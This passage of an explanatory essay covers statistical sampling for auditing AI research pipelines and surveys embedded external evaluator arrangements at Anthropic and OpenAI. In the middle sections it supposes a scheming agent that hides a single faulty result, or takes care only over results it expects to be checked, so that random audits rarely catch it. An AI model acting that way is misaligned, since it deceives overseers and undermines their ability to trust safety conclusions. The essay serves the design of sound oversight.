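The auditors could instead examine all 200 and draw the other 100 at random from the remaining 9,800. If they never miss a fault and find none, they can vouch for the 200 and say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 3 per cent of the rest are faulty. A random sample of 300 would have given a tighter limit of 1 per cent, but the looser limit seems a good trade-off when the rest of the results don't affect the decision. Financial auditors make the same trade-off when they check all the largest payments.

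Auditors can also concentrate on results that look suspicious, as long as they examine some of the others too. Vaid checked for cheating this way. A program flagged suspicious submissions. Language models then read all the flagged ones and a random tenth of the rest, without being told which experimental condition each came from.

A made-up example shows why auditors need to check unflagged results too. Suppose that a monitor flags 100 of 2,000 results. Auditors examine all 100 and confirm 60 faults, then examine 190 of the other 1,900 and find two more. They have found faults in 62 of 290 results, or 21 per cent, but this overstates the fault rate because they examined every flagged result and only a tenth of the rest. Each of the two extra faults represents about ten among the unflagged results, so the estimated total is 80 faults, or 4 per cent of the 2,000. The monitor seems to have caught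 60 of the 80, or 75 per cent. With only two faults found in the unflagged sample, that estimate is very uncertain, and the true share could be as low as about 45 per cent. If the auditors had examined only the flagged results, they could not have estimated how many faults the monitor missed.

### When one result carries the conclusion

A few misread ballots can't change the winner of an election that wasn't close. If the winner led by ten percentage points, the result can be wrong only if the machines misread at least 5 per cent of the ballots, because moving one vote from one candidate to the other changes the gap by two. If they did misread that many, a checker who never misses an error would have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one among 59 randomly chosen ballots. With a lead of one point, the checker would need 598. Officials can work out how many errors would matter because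 every ballot counts the same.

Some research results matter more than others, so a low overall fault rate gives little assurance if a safety conclusion depends on a few of them. Suppose 1 per cent of a pipeline's results are faulty and the argument for releasing a model depends on 20 particular results all being sound. If those 20 are typical and independent of one another, the chance that at least one is faulty is 18 per cent (1 − 0.99²⁰).

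The results that a safety argument relies on may well be worse than typical, because of how they are chosen. Faults such as leaked test questions make a training method look better than it is, so a developer who chooses the most impressive results will tend to pick faulty ones. If a faulty result is 20 times as likely as a sound one to become the key result, a fault rate of 1 per cent across the pipeline gives a 17 per cent chance that the key result is faulty.

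A scheming agent would need only one fault in the right place. If it hid one faulty result among 10,000, a random sample of 300 would include that result 3 per cent of the time. Auditors who notice 30 per cent of the faults in the results they check would therefore find it less than 1 per cent of the time. They would do much better to check the results that matter most, but they would still need nine independent audits of a faulty result to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing the fault. Repeating the key experiment with different models and questions would probably be a better use of the time.

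### Who draws the sample and who sees the records

The calculations so far assume that auditors can draw from everything the pipeline produced. Suppose that a developer lets them draw from only 9,000 of its 10,000 results. A clean sample of 300 rules out more than about 90 faults among the 9,000 but gives no evidence about the other 1,000. If all of those were faulty, nearly 11 per cent of the results could be faulty overall. The developer might have excluded them without meaning to hide anything, for example because they came from old projects or runs that crashed.

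The draw also has to be unpredictable and come after the results are final, because an agent that knew which of its results people would check could take care over those and neglect the others. Colorado officials roll ten-sided dice in public to start the procedure that picks the ballots.

Testing only a finished model also leaves out earlier stages of development. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests shortly before release could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier. It wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees.

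Anthropic has gone some way towards this. In October 2026, its *An update on independent evaluators* announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a company's systems as well as the company does. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings but has no veto over their conclusions.

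An earlier review shows what outsiders can find when they see more than the published report. In February, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) received unpublished material and found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a negative one, an error that is hard to spot without seeing the answers. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, though many reviewers could have criticised its size. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate.

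METR's next project at Anthropic, an estimate of how much AI is speeding up the company's research, shows the limits of the arrangement. METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up their own work. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

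The team was also small. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts it at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks, or roughly 1,100 hours of work. If such a team did nothing but ten-hour audits of research results, it could complete about 110. If those audits found no faults, the team could conclude that the fault rate was below 2.7 per cent if its auditors caught every fault, or below 9 per cent if they caught 30 per cent of them.

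OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

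The terms of access vary between assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and a selection of internal alignment tests. Transluce will also see many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and must approve the staff who take part. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

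METR's assessment at OpenAI comes closest to audit sampling. OpenAI's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let METR sample records from the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including intermediate versions of the model and the output of OpenAI's own monitors. METR can set its priorities within that run and look for misbehaviour that the monitors missed. This freedom is important, but METR's findings will apply directly only to that one run.

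Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

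These projects mostly examine models, monitors and the pace of research, not whether a large collection of alignment results is sound. An audit of such a collection might be easier to publish. Readers would need to know how many results the auditors could draw from, how they drew the sample, how many faults they found, and how many planted faults they caught, and none of this would help a competitor train a model. Readers would still have to trust the auditors about what counted as a fault and which results the safety argument depended on.

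Confidential disclosure to a public body is another option. In early December Anthropic declined to give METR's unredacted report to a committee of the British House of Commons. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the material but no reason to withhold it from Parliament, and asked for a confidential copy within a week.
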